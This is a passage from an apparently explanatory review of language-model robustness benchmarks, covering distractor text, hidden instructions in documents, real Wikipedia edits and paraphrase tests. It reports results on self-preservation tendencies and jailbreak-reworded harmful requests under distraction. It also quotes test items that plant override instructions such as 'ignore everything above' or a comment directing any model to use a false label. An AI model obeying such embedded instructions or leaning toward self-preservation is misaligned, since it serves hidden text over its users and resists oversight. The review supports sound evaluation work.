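| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3 (15.2) | 17.9 (13.2) | 34.2 (24.7) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1 (13.0) | 23.8 (19.0) | 30.3 (20.6) |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.2 (14.3) | 16.1 (15.4) | 40.5 (36.3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 (21.9) | 20.4 (18.0) | 43.9 (35.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2 (25.4) | 29.2 (23.3) | 80.6 (44.7) |

*Relative drop in %.*

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models, and the paper's conference listing repeats the figure. It comes from the last row, which is for a small model with 8 billion parameters.

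It also depends on a single dataset. The harmonic mean of *n* scores is

*n* ÷ (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ).

The 8-billion-parameter model's harmonic mean over 11 scores fell from 32.4 without distractors to 6.3 with hard negatives. Its score on TauBench Retail was 0.8, whose reciprocal is 1.25. The reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to only 0.49, so the harmonic mean is 11 ÷ 1.74 = 6.3. If the Retail score had been 1.7, the harmonic mean would have been 10.2 and the drop 69%. The ordinary average also fell a lot, from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%.

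Hard negatives did the most harm to every model on both the ordinary average and the harmonic mean, though for gpt-oss-120b they were only slightly worse than random chats on the ordinary average. Random chats did more harm than random documents to four of the seven models. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the three that did worse with random documents, partly because of MultihopRAG, where it scored 41.0 with random documents and 65.3 with random chats. Without that dataset, it did worse with random chats on the ordinary average but still did worse with random documents on the harmonic mean.

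The losses behind these averages also vary widely by dataset. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, five datasets account for 86% of the points lost to hard negatives: MultihopRAG, Musique, BBEH-Mini, BBQ and TauBench Retail. On the other six, its score fell by an average of 6 points with hard negatives and 14 with random chats.

### Signs of trouble in the set-up

Some of the scores are hard to explain by distraction alone. On MultihopRAG, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 on the same test in the main results but 61.0 in a later table, where it is the untrained baseline. Qwen3-4B's score on BBQ with random documents is 54.0 in one table and 91.0 in the other. Differences this large suggest that the prompt or another setting changed between the two experiments.

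DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 17.4 on GPQA-Diamond with random documents, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lee and colleagues count a question as solved if any of eight attempts is right, unless the dataset has its own scoring rule. With eight attempts, guessing would score about 90% (1 − 0.75⁸), which makes the result even stranger. Perhaps many replies contained no usable answer, the problem that had spoiled some earlier results with random passages, or perhaps this dataset used fewer attempts.

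### Did the hard negatives leave the answer alone?

BBQ tests for stereotypes with questions that often cannot be answered from the information given. In one example, two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, refuse to sign a permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is "not enough information." With a hard negative added, the model answered Noor. Its reasoning refers to a passage in which Noor, at home with her husband Omar, listens to him and accepts his view. If the added text does contain such a scene, it is evidence about the question, and "not enough information" is no longer clearly right.

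The instructions may have made this worse. In another published transcript, the model's reasoning repeats an instruction that "each document advocates for one specific option". A prompt with that line would instruct the model to treat the distractor as evidence.

In TauBench, a language model plays the customer and follows a written brief. The published hard negative for this task reads like an extension of that brief. It is addressed to the customer and adds thoughts about frequent-flyer status and a half-remembered offer of a free checked bag. If the researchers added it to the brief, the simulated customer may have behaved differently, which would partly explain the lower score. The Retail results give some reason to suspect this, because six of the seven models scored between 20.0 and 26.3 with distractors, even though their scores without them ranged from 48.7 to 74.8.

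These two problems affect two of the five datasets that produced most of Gemini's drop, and the conflicting MultihopRAG scores affect a third dataset. Hard negatives may well be the most harmful of the three kinds of text, but NoisyBench's results probably overstate how much more harmful they are.

### Random text and misalignment

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random distractors can cause "emergent misalignment", meaning that a model starts to give harmful or biased answers although nobody tried to provoke them. They cite drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but their table lists the two lower scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

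Better support comes from Survival-Instinct, which tests for a tendency towards self-preservation. Random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7, and random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7 to 49.5. But a lower score on a questionnaire could also mean that the model was distracted from the question.

In a separate experiment, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more harmful requests when random documents were placed before them. The requests had been reworded to get past a model's safety training. Refusals rose from 36% to 50% on one collection and from 40% to 48% on another. Refusals of harmless questions did not increase in the same way.

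### Similar text and longer reasoning

To study why some distractors do more harm, Lee and colleagues measured how similar each distractor's vector was to its question's vector and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. On the four datasets they show, accuracy fell as similarity rose, and the models wrote longer reasoning before answering. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models do not seem to have written more simply because they had more to read. Lee and colleagues think the models were checking whether the similar text was relevant.

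That explanation is plausible, but the groups mix all three kinds of distractor. The most similar group is probably mostly hard negatives, and the least similar group mostly random text. The trend may therefore repeat the earlier comparison between hard negatives and random text, including any hard negatives that changed the answer. A cleaner test would compare more and less similar hard negatives for the same question.

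Long reasoning was also associated with wrong answers. The researchers generated five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy at each rank. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on Musique and TauBench Retail and less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on all four.

The method comes from an earlier study, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which built tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One example is a simple counting question about an apple and an orange. The distractor is a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange.

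In QMFOL, the benchmark of logic problems with irrelevant rules, turning reasoning on greatly reduced the harm from distractors. This does not necessarily conflict with the NoisyBench result, because QMFOL compared a model with and without reasoning, while NoisyBench compared longer and shorter responses from a model that was already reasoning. A response may also be long because the model is confused, in which case cutting it short would not help.

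Mixing the three kinds of distractor produced another result that the averages obscure. Lee and colleagues kept the total length the same and conclude that mixtures do more harm than any single kind. For the two Qwen models, this is true only of the mixture of all three:

| Distractors | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives only | 44.0 | 40.5 | 80.6 |
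| Hard negatives and random documents | 39.0 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| Hard negatives and random chats | 35.3 | 32.0 | 72.5 |
| All three | 53.4 | 45.1 | 80.6 |

*Relative drop in %, based on the harmonic mean.*

Replacing part of the hard negatives with one kind of random text reduced the drop for all three models. That makes sense if hard negatives do more harm per word, but it doesn't explain why adding the third kind made the drop larger again. The last column is especially unreliable because the harmonic mean depends heavily on one very low score.

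### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues then tried to make three of the models more robust. Prompting them to pick out the relevant material made little consistent difference. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, lowered the two Qwen models' averages by 29% to 41%.

Reinforcement learning worked better. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. The basic version rewards only a correct final answer, which a model can reach by remembering or guessing it, without separating the useful text from the distractor. The researchers therefore added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). To earn it, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its response, and a second model checks whether that part matches a reference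 text.

The table shows the results with hard negatives, again as ordinary averages:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and evidence | Total relative gain | Published relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 40.8 | 42.9 | 25% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 58% | 307% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 5% | 7% |

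Training helped the two smaller models a great deal and the largest one only a little. Most of the smaller models' improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and the reward for evidence added another 2 to 3 points. The abstract gives a different impression because it lists training on answers alone among the methods that fail to ensure robustness.

One of the largest published gains appears to be overstated because of a calculation error. Lee and colleagues report that, with random documents, RARE raised Qwen3-4B's harmonic mean from 35.7 to 55.5, a gain of 55%. But the eleven scores in that row of their table have a harmonic mean of 44.7, which is a gain of 25%.

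The models trained with RARE scored about 1 point higher on clean questions on average, whereas BiDAF became worse on them after its training on added sentences. But Lee and colleagues produced the written training distractors with the same procedure as those in the test, so the models may have partly learned to recognise that kind of document. A test with distractors from another source would show how far the improvement extends.

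### When stray text looks like an instruction

Unlike documents, chat logs contain requests. When Lee and colleagues put the log after the question rather than before it, the models tended to respond to the last message in the log instead of answering the question.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of confusion directly with 504 test cases, each a conversation containing 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of role-play or translation. The model should keep following its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set up the assistant), which sets a different task. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) also tests this directly, by having models process text that is itself an instruction. For example, a model might have to translate a maths question without answering it.

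*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that hides smaller instructions inside ordinary working documents. Each test item combines one of 13 tasks, such as translating a text, extracting names and dates, or turning data into a table, with three distractions picked at random from a list of about 40. Some distractions concern format or length, such as "output JSON" or a word limit. Others are requests to write a poem, explain something for a child, or ignore everything above.

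Gemini 3 Pro turns the three distractions into side remarks, to-do notes, forwarded messages or bits of a web page, and works them into a document. In the same step, it writes a correct answer and five yes-or-no checks. These cover whether the response completed the main task, whether it ignored each of the three distractions (one check each), and whether its format is right. The researchers checked all of these by hand and corrected about 2%.

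The items come in three formats. The instruction and document are in one message, the document comes first and the instruction follows in a later message, or the instruction is in the system prompt. GPT-4o grades each response, which passes only if it satisfies all five checks.

### Larger models did worse

Su and colleagues' main result comes from Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off. The pass rate, averaged over the three formats, fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 59.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 37.6% for the largest (235 billion).

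The strict scoring makes this difference look larger than it would on individual checks. A model that independently passed each check 92% of the time would pass all five 66% of the time (0.92⁵), while a rate of 82% per check would give 37%. So the smallest model may have passed about 92% of individual checks and the large model about 82%.

Turning reasoning on made the dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for each token and have up to 32 billion of them, worse. The three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, improved, including the largest. Su and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of design from that of size, because no dense Qwen3 model is as large as the largest mixture-of-experts model. The trend does not extend to all models. The leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better,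 though none was fully robust. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the items and the correct answers.

In NoisyBench, larger Qwen3 models were more robust, with most of the improvement coming between 4 and 8 billion parameters. This result most likely differs from DistractionIF's because the two benchmarks test different abilities. A larger model may be better both at judging whether a passage helps to answer a question and at noticing a request and carrying it out. A very small model might pass some of DistractionIF's checks because it cannot follow several instructions at once.

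Su and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities that the models assign to text. They took 131 items on which the 235-billion model had failed all five checks. For each smaller model, they measured how surprising it found the correct answer and the large model's failed one. The measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model gives to each one. A lower value means the text is less surprising to the model.

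| Qwen3 model | Correct answer | Distracted answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

*Mean perplexity, and distracted ÷ correct.*

The ratio rises at 1.7 billion parameters, then shrinks as the models get larger. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are losing the ability to tell a distracted answer from a correct one. But the trend may have a simpler explanation, because the distracted answers come from the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, and the correct ones from Gemini. A 32-billion Qwen3 model probably writes more like the 235-billion model than a 0.6-billion one does, so it would assign lower perplexity to that model's answers, whether or not they were distracted. Measuring perplexity on correct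 answers from the 235-billion model would help separate the two explanations.

As in NoisyBench, reinforcement learning reduced the problem. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 new items in the single-message format and rewarded each response according to the share of the five checks it passed.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Document first, instruction later | 63.4 | 66.3 |
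| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFEval, a general test of following instructions | 82.1 | 83.0 |

*Score in %.*

The largest gain was in a format the model had not trained on, so it had learned more than how to handle one layout. The general test shows that the model had not simply become less willing to follow instructions. But the training items came from the same generator as the test items and used the same kinds of distraction.

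### Is the right behaviour always clear?

The right response in DistractionIF depends on what the user wants, which is harder to check than the answer to a maths problem. The prompt used to generate its documents specifies distractions that people would "subconsciously want to follow".

In one clear item, the user supplies a chat log from a software team and asks the model to classify its intent into one of four categories. A comment in the log contains an instruction for any "intelligent model" reading it to use the label CRITICAL_BLOCKER, which is not one of the four. The correct answer is "Code Refactoring". The other two distractions are a reminder about Python style and a ban on mathematical formulas. A model that replies with just a category passes both checks automatically, so the item effectively contains only one distraction.

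In another item, the user asks for the names, places, times and events in a report about a server failure. In the comments at the end, a manager requests the key points as a numbered list for a weekly summary. One of the judge's checks is whether the response ignored that request. But the user did not specify a format, and numbered lists are a common way to present extracted facts. The judge could not tell whether a model used one because of the manager's request or would have done so anyway.

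The system-prompt format can be more ambiguous. In one item, the system prompt asks the model to continue whatever text the user provides. The user's message is a ghost story about a lighthouse keeper, interrupted by a notice to ignore all previous context, a demand to answer only yes or no, and a note limiting the output to ten tokens for mobile screens. The first two are clearly stray text, but the third could be a real instruction, since it is in the user's own message and a user might well want a short reply.

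Editing tasks also raise the question of what to do with the comments themselves. Su and colleagues treat the whole document as material to process and credit smaller models with preserving its notes and formatting. But a person asked to polish a colleague's draft might reasonably act on a note that says "revise this paragraph", or delete the note. If the document is itself a prompt the user wants improved, "output as JSON" may be a requirement to keep.

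Su and colleagues report no human scores, so we don't know how often people would agree with the checks. They also don't report results for the same documents without the comments, so the pass rates reflect both distraction and ordinary mistakes on the main task, and we can't calculate how much the comments lowered them. Larger models probably make fewer ordinary mistakes, so a comparison with clean documents might show an even steeper trend with size. It would also show whether the smallest model scored 66% because it resists distraction or because the check of the main task is lenient.

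## Edits made by real writers

Stray text is only one way real input differs from a benchmark. People also misspell words, rephrase questions and revise documents, usually without a language model in mind. These edits are realistic, but the writers were not trying to preserve the answer to a test question, so the tester has to check whether it changed.

Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk made an early comparison of artificial and real misspellings in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018). The artificial ones were similar to those in StressTest's noise test, and the real ones came from sources such as corrections to French and German Wikipedia articles. They inserted a real misspelling for every word that had one in their list, so each error was natural but the text contained far more errors than a person would make. Both kinds of misspelling harmed translation,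 and training a system on artificial errors did not protect it against real ones.

### Two versions of a Wikipedia passage

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used whole edits instead of single misspellings. Many reading-comprehension datasets take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its articles. The researchers built their tests in four steps:

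1. They collected the revision history of each article and compared every version with the one before it.
2. They kept paragraphs that an editor had modified, provided both versions were longer than 500 characters.
3. They looked for the dataset's passages among the earlier versions and paired each with the later one. If a passage matched several times, they picked one match at random.
4. They kept a question only if all its accepted answers still appeared in the edited passage. For questions that the passage could not answer, they looked for the plausible wrong answers that annotators had marked.

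The questions and accepted answers stayed the same, so a model's scores on the two versions form a pair.

One passage lists business leaders who attended the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. A later editor added nine names, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs and chief executive of a different company. This addition was unintentionally very similar to an AddSent distractor. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had attended the university, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B answered Corzine before the edit and Winkelreid after it.

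### Most edits did little harm on SQuAD

Wu and colleagues first tested 16 encoder models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which select an answer from the passage instead of writing one. The average relative drop in F1 was only 0.5% on the original SQuAD and 0.9% on SQuAD 2.0, a later version with unanswerable questions. No model lost more than about 1.5% on either. On SQuAD 2.0, scores fell by 2.2% on answerable questions and rose slightly on unanswerable ones, probably because the edits made the models a little more likely to predict that a question had no answer.

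Larger models gave similar results. Most lost less than 1.5%, though Falcon 7B lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each improved slightly on one of the two datasets.

Some edits helped. In one case, an editor expanded a list of cancers that a virus can cause. BERT had wrongly answered a question about a fourth source of tumour antigens, which the passage does not mention, but after the edit it correctly classified the question as unanswerable. The researchers found 85 passage pairs on which at least two encoders went from wrong to right, and 210 on which at least one went from right to wrong. Because the thresholds differ, these counts do not show what share of edits helped, harmed or made no difference.

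Whether an edit caused errors depended more on its location than on its size or its purpose, such as tidying the prose or adding a fact, both of which mattered little. Among answerable questions, the edit left the answer sentence untouched in 71.5% of cases where every encoder stayed right and 34.5% of cases where at least one went wrong.

Artificial changes to SQuAD have usually lowered scores more than real edits have. A single AddOneSent distractor lowered the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet by more than 15 points. Kostić and colleagues had a language model reword SQuAD, and average F1 across 23 models fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with changes to sentence structure. The models and questions differ between studies, so this comparison is rough. The rewording also altered many words at once, while a Wikipedia editor may change only a phrase.

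### The 22% drop on DROP

The drops were larger on seven other datasets. Wu and colleagues tested 13 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters:

| Dataset | What the questions are like | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | −22.24% |
| AdversarialQA (BERT) | Written by people to fool BERT | −12.67% |
| AdversarialQA (RoBERTa) | Written to fool RoBERTa | −11.06% |
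| AdversarialQA (BiDAF) | Written to fool BiDAF | −11.02% |
| TyDi QA | Factual questions | −8.62% |
| HotpotQA | Facts from several paragraphs | −4.71% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no | −3.89% |

The researchers conclude that natural edits seriously impair the models' ability to reason with quantities. But their check that the original answer still holds after an edit is weak for DROP. Suppose a passage reports field goals of 45 and 42 yards, and the question asks for the difference, which is 3. If an editor corrects 45 to 43, the answer becomes 1, but a simple text search still finds the 3 in "43". A model that reads the new passage correctly would be marked wrong. BoolQ has a similar problem, since finding the word "yes" in a passage would not show that the answer is still yes.

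The results for individual models also vary widely. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 lost 7.8%, while the 1-billion version lost 43.2%. Several of the 13 figures are close to simple fractions such as 1/5, 2/9 and 2/11, which suggests that the test contained few questions. The human check covered SQuAD 2.0 but none of these seven datasets, so the 22% probably includes both model errors and questions whose correct answers the edits had changed.

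### Edits chosen because models failed

Wu and colleagues also built two harder tests from SQuAD by searching for the edits that made the most encoders fail. At least one of the 16 encoders had failed on each question in these tests. GPT-4o, which was not used in the selection, had its score fall from 93.2% to 85.9% on the first test and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the second.

To check whether people could answer the questions behind such failures, the researchers gave them the edited passages from the 210 pairs on which an encoder had gone wrong. Two people answered each question and a third settled disagreements. They gave an accepted answer in 86% of cases. Some of the other 14% may be ordinary human mistakes, but it is unclear how many, because nobody answered the same questions from the original passages.

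Even so, 14% is large compared with GPT-4o's losses. GPT-4o had a net loss of 17 correct answers out of 234 on the first test and 22 out of 442 on the second. If 14% of the questions in each test no longer had their original answer, about 33 and 62 questions would be affected, enough to account for both drops. The 14% comes from a different sample, so this explanation is only a possibility, but it makes the drops weak evidence that GPT-4o misread the edited passages.

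The researchers then returned to Belinkov and Bisk's question about training. They retrained six encoders on the usual data plus about 5,300 edited passages:

| Model | Original, before | Edited, before | Original, after | Edited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 | 70.2 | 80.1 | 67.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 | 74.8 | 86.6 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 76.5 |
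| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 | 78.8 | 90.9 | 81.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 | 78.5 | 91.8 | 81.5 |

*F1 on the first of the two harder tests, before and after retraining.*

Four of the six models improved on the edited passages and two got worse. All six improved on the second test. Training on artificial changes, such as swapped letters or deleted words, also helped, sometimes more than training on real edits. That differs from the result in machine translation.

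The gains may come partly or wholly from retraining itself. The test contains questions that these particular encoders got wrong, and an encoder retrained on its original data, without the added examples, might get some of them right. Copies of ALBERT that differed only in their random seed often failed on different CheckList cases. Running this control would show how much of the improvement came from the added examples.

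### FLUKE and machine-written rewording

Wikipedia editors made their changes for their own reasons, whereas other studies imitate such changes, often with a language model, which lets the tester apply one kind at a time. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of change, from misspellings to a rewrite in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. It used about 100 items for each kind of change in each of six tasks.

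Their score is the share of items on which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Like a CheckList failure rate, it can be much larger than the drop in accuracy.

| Task | Spelling | Punctuation | Active to passive | Casual style | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 5.0 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Working out who a pronoun refers to | 5.5 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
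| Spotting contradictions in a dialogue | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 11.1 |
| Film-review sentiment | 2.1 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| School maths | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 12.8 |

*Items whose result changed, in %, averaged over eight models for the first four tasks and five for the last two. For names, the score is the average change in F1.*

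Fluent rewording changed more results than misspellings or altered punctuation in nearly every comparison. The gap was largest for pronouns, where sentence structure often shows what the pronoun refers to. The main exception was finding names, where changing capital letters altered results by 11.5% because capitals help identify names.

A punctuation edit changes a single mark, while a Singlish version may change most of a sentence, so the table does not show that rewording is more harmful per word changed. The score also counts improvements as failures. Replacing names and objects with ones from regions such as Africa or Oceania altered results in the name-finding task by 25.8%, but in most cases the models did better afterwards.

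Chance also adds to the scores. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 ran at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, and the researchers did not subtract the changes that would occur with unaltered text. In school maths, GPT-5's results changed on only one problem out of 100 with altered punctuation, one with the passive voice and four with casual style. These differences are too small to rank the three kinds of edit.

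Some edits affected larger models less. On school maths, misspellings changed 10% of results for Llama 3.1 8B and 2% for both the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions. A casual style changed 16% of results for the 8B model and 6% for each of the larger two. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit had been made did not consistently help.

### When paraphrase changes answers in both directions

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, 2024) compared paraphrases to superficial changes such as typos, missing punctuation, extra spaces and changed capitalization. They argue that the relative drop in score is a poor measure when changes can help as well as harm. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a relative drop of 87.5%, but the reverse is a gain of 700%. If the model got the original question wrong, its score is zero and the relative drop is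 undefined.

They instead adapt Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

*h* = (2/π) × (arcsin √*p*₂ − arcsin √*p*₁),

where *p*₁ is the score on the original question and *p*₂ the average score on its altered versions. Dividing by π keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the model gets the original right and four of five versions right, *h* is about −0.30. If it gets the original wrong and one of five versions right, *h* is about +0.30. Averaging *h* over all questions lets gains and losses cancel, while averaging its size without the sign measures how much the results move in either direction.

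| Dataset | Original | Superficial | Paraphrase | Movement, superficial | Movement, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 37 | 32 | 34 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 89 | 88 | 85 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| SIGA (abusive statements) | 80 | 79 | 77 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

*Llama 3 70B. The first three columns show accuracy in %, and the last two the average size of* h.

Paraphrases lowered accuracy more than superficial changes did on BoolQ and SIGA, but on PopQA accuracy fell by 3 points with paraphrases and 5 with superficial changes. Ackerman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that paraphrases lowered performance more on all three datasets. Paraphrases did cause more changes in performance, up or down, on all three, so on PopQA they must have produced more gains to offset the losses. On BoolQ, paraphrases also lowered accuracy more than adding a randomly chosen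 passage as a distractor, which lowered it by only 1 point.

### Typos cost more in Brittlebench

Newer models gave the opposite ranking. For each group of changes, Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the most harmful one, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
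| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

*Drop in points.*

The disagreement with FLUKE probably comes partly from the different measures. If a paraphrase makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same but 20 results change. The paraphrases also differ. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote theirs, may have put the questions into more standard language that is easy for other models. FLUKE instructed GPT-4o to write slang or Singlish, which moves the text away from standard English. The conflicting rankings are evidence against the idea that all mild changes have the same effect.

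Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They mark each version of each question 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, then split the variance of those marks:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

If *pᵢ* is the share of versions of question *i* that the model gets right, the variance within that question is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the within-question variance. The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance.

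For some models, the altered wording accounts for up to half of the variance. A few unstable questions can produce a share this high. Suppose a model always answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other five right in half of their versions. The average variance within a question is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Overall accuracy is 97.5%, so the total variance is 0.975 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0244, and the brittleness score is 51%. The score is high because the total variance is so small. It also includes ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers ran each version once.

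Small changes can still affect comparisons between models with similar scores. In Brittlebench, a single kind of change altered the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases.

### Did the edit change the question?

If 5% of edits change the correct answer and the tester keeps the old one, a perfect model will lose about 5 points. A small drop is therefore hard to interpret unless people have checked the altered items, and the five studies did this to very different degrees:

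| Study | Who made the changes | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Wikipedia editors | 210 passage pairs from SQuAD 2.0 on which a model had failed |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | GPT-4o | The altered items, in two stages for four tasks and one for the other two |
| Ackerman and colleagues | Software, plus paraphrase templates written by people for PopQA | No check of the answers reported |
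| Kostić and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | No check reported |
| Romanou and colleagues | Software and GPT-4o | A sample of the changes most likely to alter meaning |

FLUKE checks its changes most thoroughly. For the four classification tasks, crowd workers first judged whether each change was correct and fluent. They accepted 93% of the casual rewrites but only about three-quarters of the changes to passive voice and of the replacements with synonyms and related words. Other workers then answered the altered items without seeing the original answers, and the researchers discarded items that had become unclear. For the maths and instruction tasks, the researchers skipped the first stage and checked the answers themselves.

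A small edit can easily spoil an item. In one maths problem about blue birds, GPT-4o replaced "blue" with the invented word "sprat" in one place. Nobody could tell whether sprat birds were blue, so the researchers rejected the problem. In another, adding "not" to a statement about which pupils were in a school team changed the answer but left the problem solvable, so they kept it and updated the answer.

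Negation changed the correct label in 53% of the film-review items and 49% of the pronoun items. Without relabelling, about half of the labels in those tests would have been wrong. These changes also mean that FLUKE's high scores for negation, such as 30.0% on dialogue contradictions, mostly measure whether a model responds to a change in meaning rather than whether it ignores a harmless edit.

The lack of a check matters most for the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, which turned "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities". On MMLU, where synonyms also replaced words in the answer options, they lowered scores by about 6 points more than changes to sentence structure did. On SQuAD, where the researchers told the model to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, the difference was less than 1 point of F1. The tasks differ in other ways, but this suggests that much of the damage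 on MMLU came from replacing technical terms in the answer options.

Synonym replacement also tended to lower MMLU scores more for larger models, with a correlation of 0.84 between size (on a logarithmic scale) and the drop. Lost terms could help explain this, since removing a term like "hierarchy of needs" does more harm to a model that has learned it. Some of the smallest models also started near chance, so their scores could not drop much. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original four-option questions and lost only 0.9 points. On SQuAD, where even that model started at 71.5 F1, larger models tended to lose less.

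## Why some distractions are harder than others

A fact about cats had no measurable effect on DeepSeek R1, while clauses like the one about five small kiwis lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 32 points. The most obvious difference is that the kiwis are part of the quantity the model has to calculate. But distractors also differ in length, in whether the testers selected them for causing failures, and in whether every test item gets the same words. Most tests vary several of these at once, though a few studies vary one and hold the others roughly constant.

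### Similarity to the material that matters

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence stating a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences and asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, for the code. The model was always right when the other sentences were unrelated filler or gave numbers in the same format under a different label, such as "backup code". Accuracy fell to between 0% and 7% when the other sentences repeated the secret-code sentence word for word except for the number.

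The researchers then fixed the total at 50 distractors and varied how many were near-copies of the evidence. The last row of the table is a calculation added here for comparison.

| Near-copies among 50 distractors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Guessing among the matching sentences | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

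*Accuracy in %, from 15 trials per column.*

A single near-copy cut the model's accuracy by a third, and Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that confusable text matters more than the amount of text. But the near-copies seem to have made the question unanswerable, which breaks the basic condition for a perturbation test. The sentences differ only in the number, and nothing in the question indicates which number is wanted. Even a reader with a perfect memory would have to guess, and with *k* near-copies would be right 1/(*k* + 1) of the time. The model's results are close to that rate throughout, given that one answer is worth about 7 points. The "backup code" result is more informative because, although those sentences were also very similar to the evidence, both a reader and a small model could tell them apart from it.

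The same researchers ran a second, fairer experiment. Each input held 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and one record answered a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?"

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about unrelated objects | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Other kinds of fact from the same fictional world | 100.0 | 100.0 |
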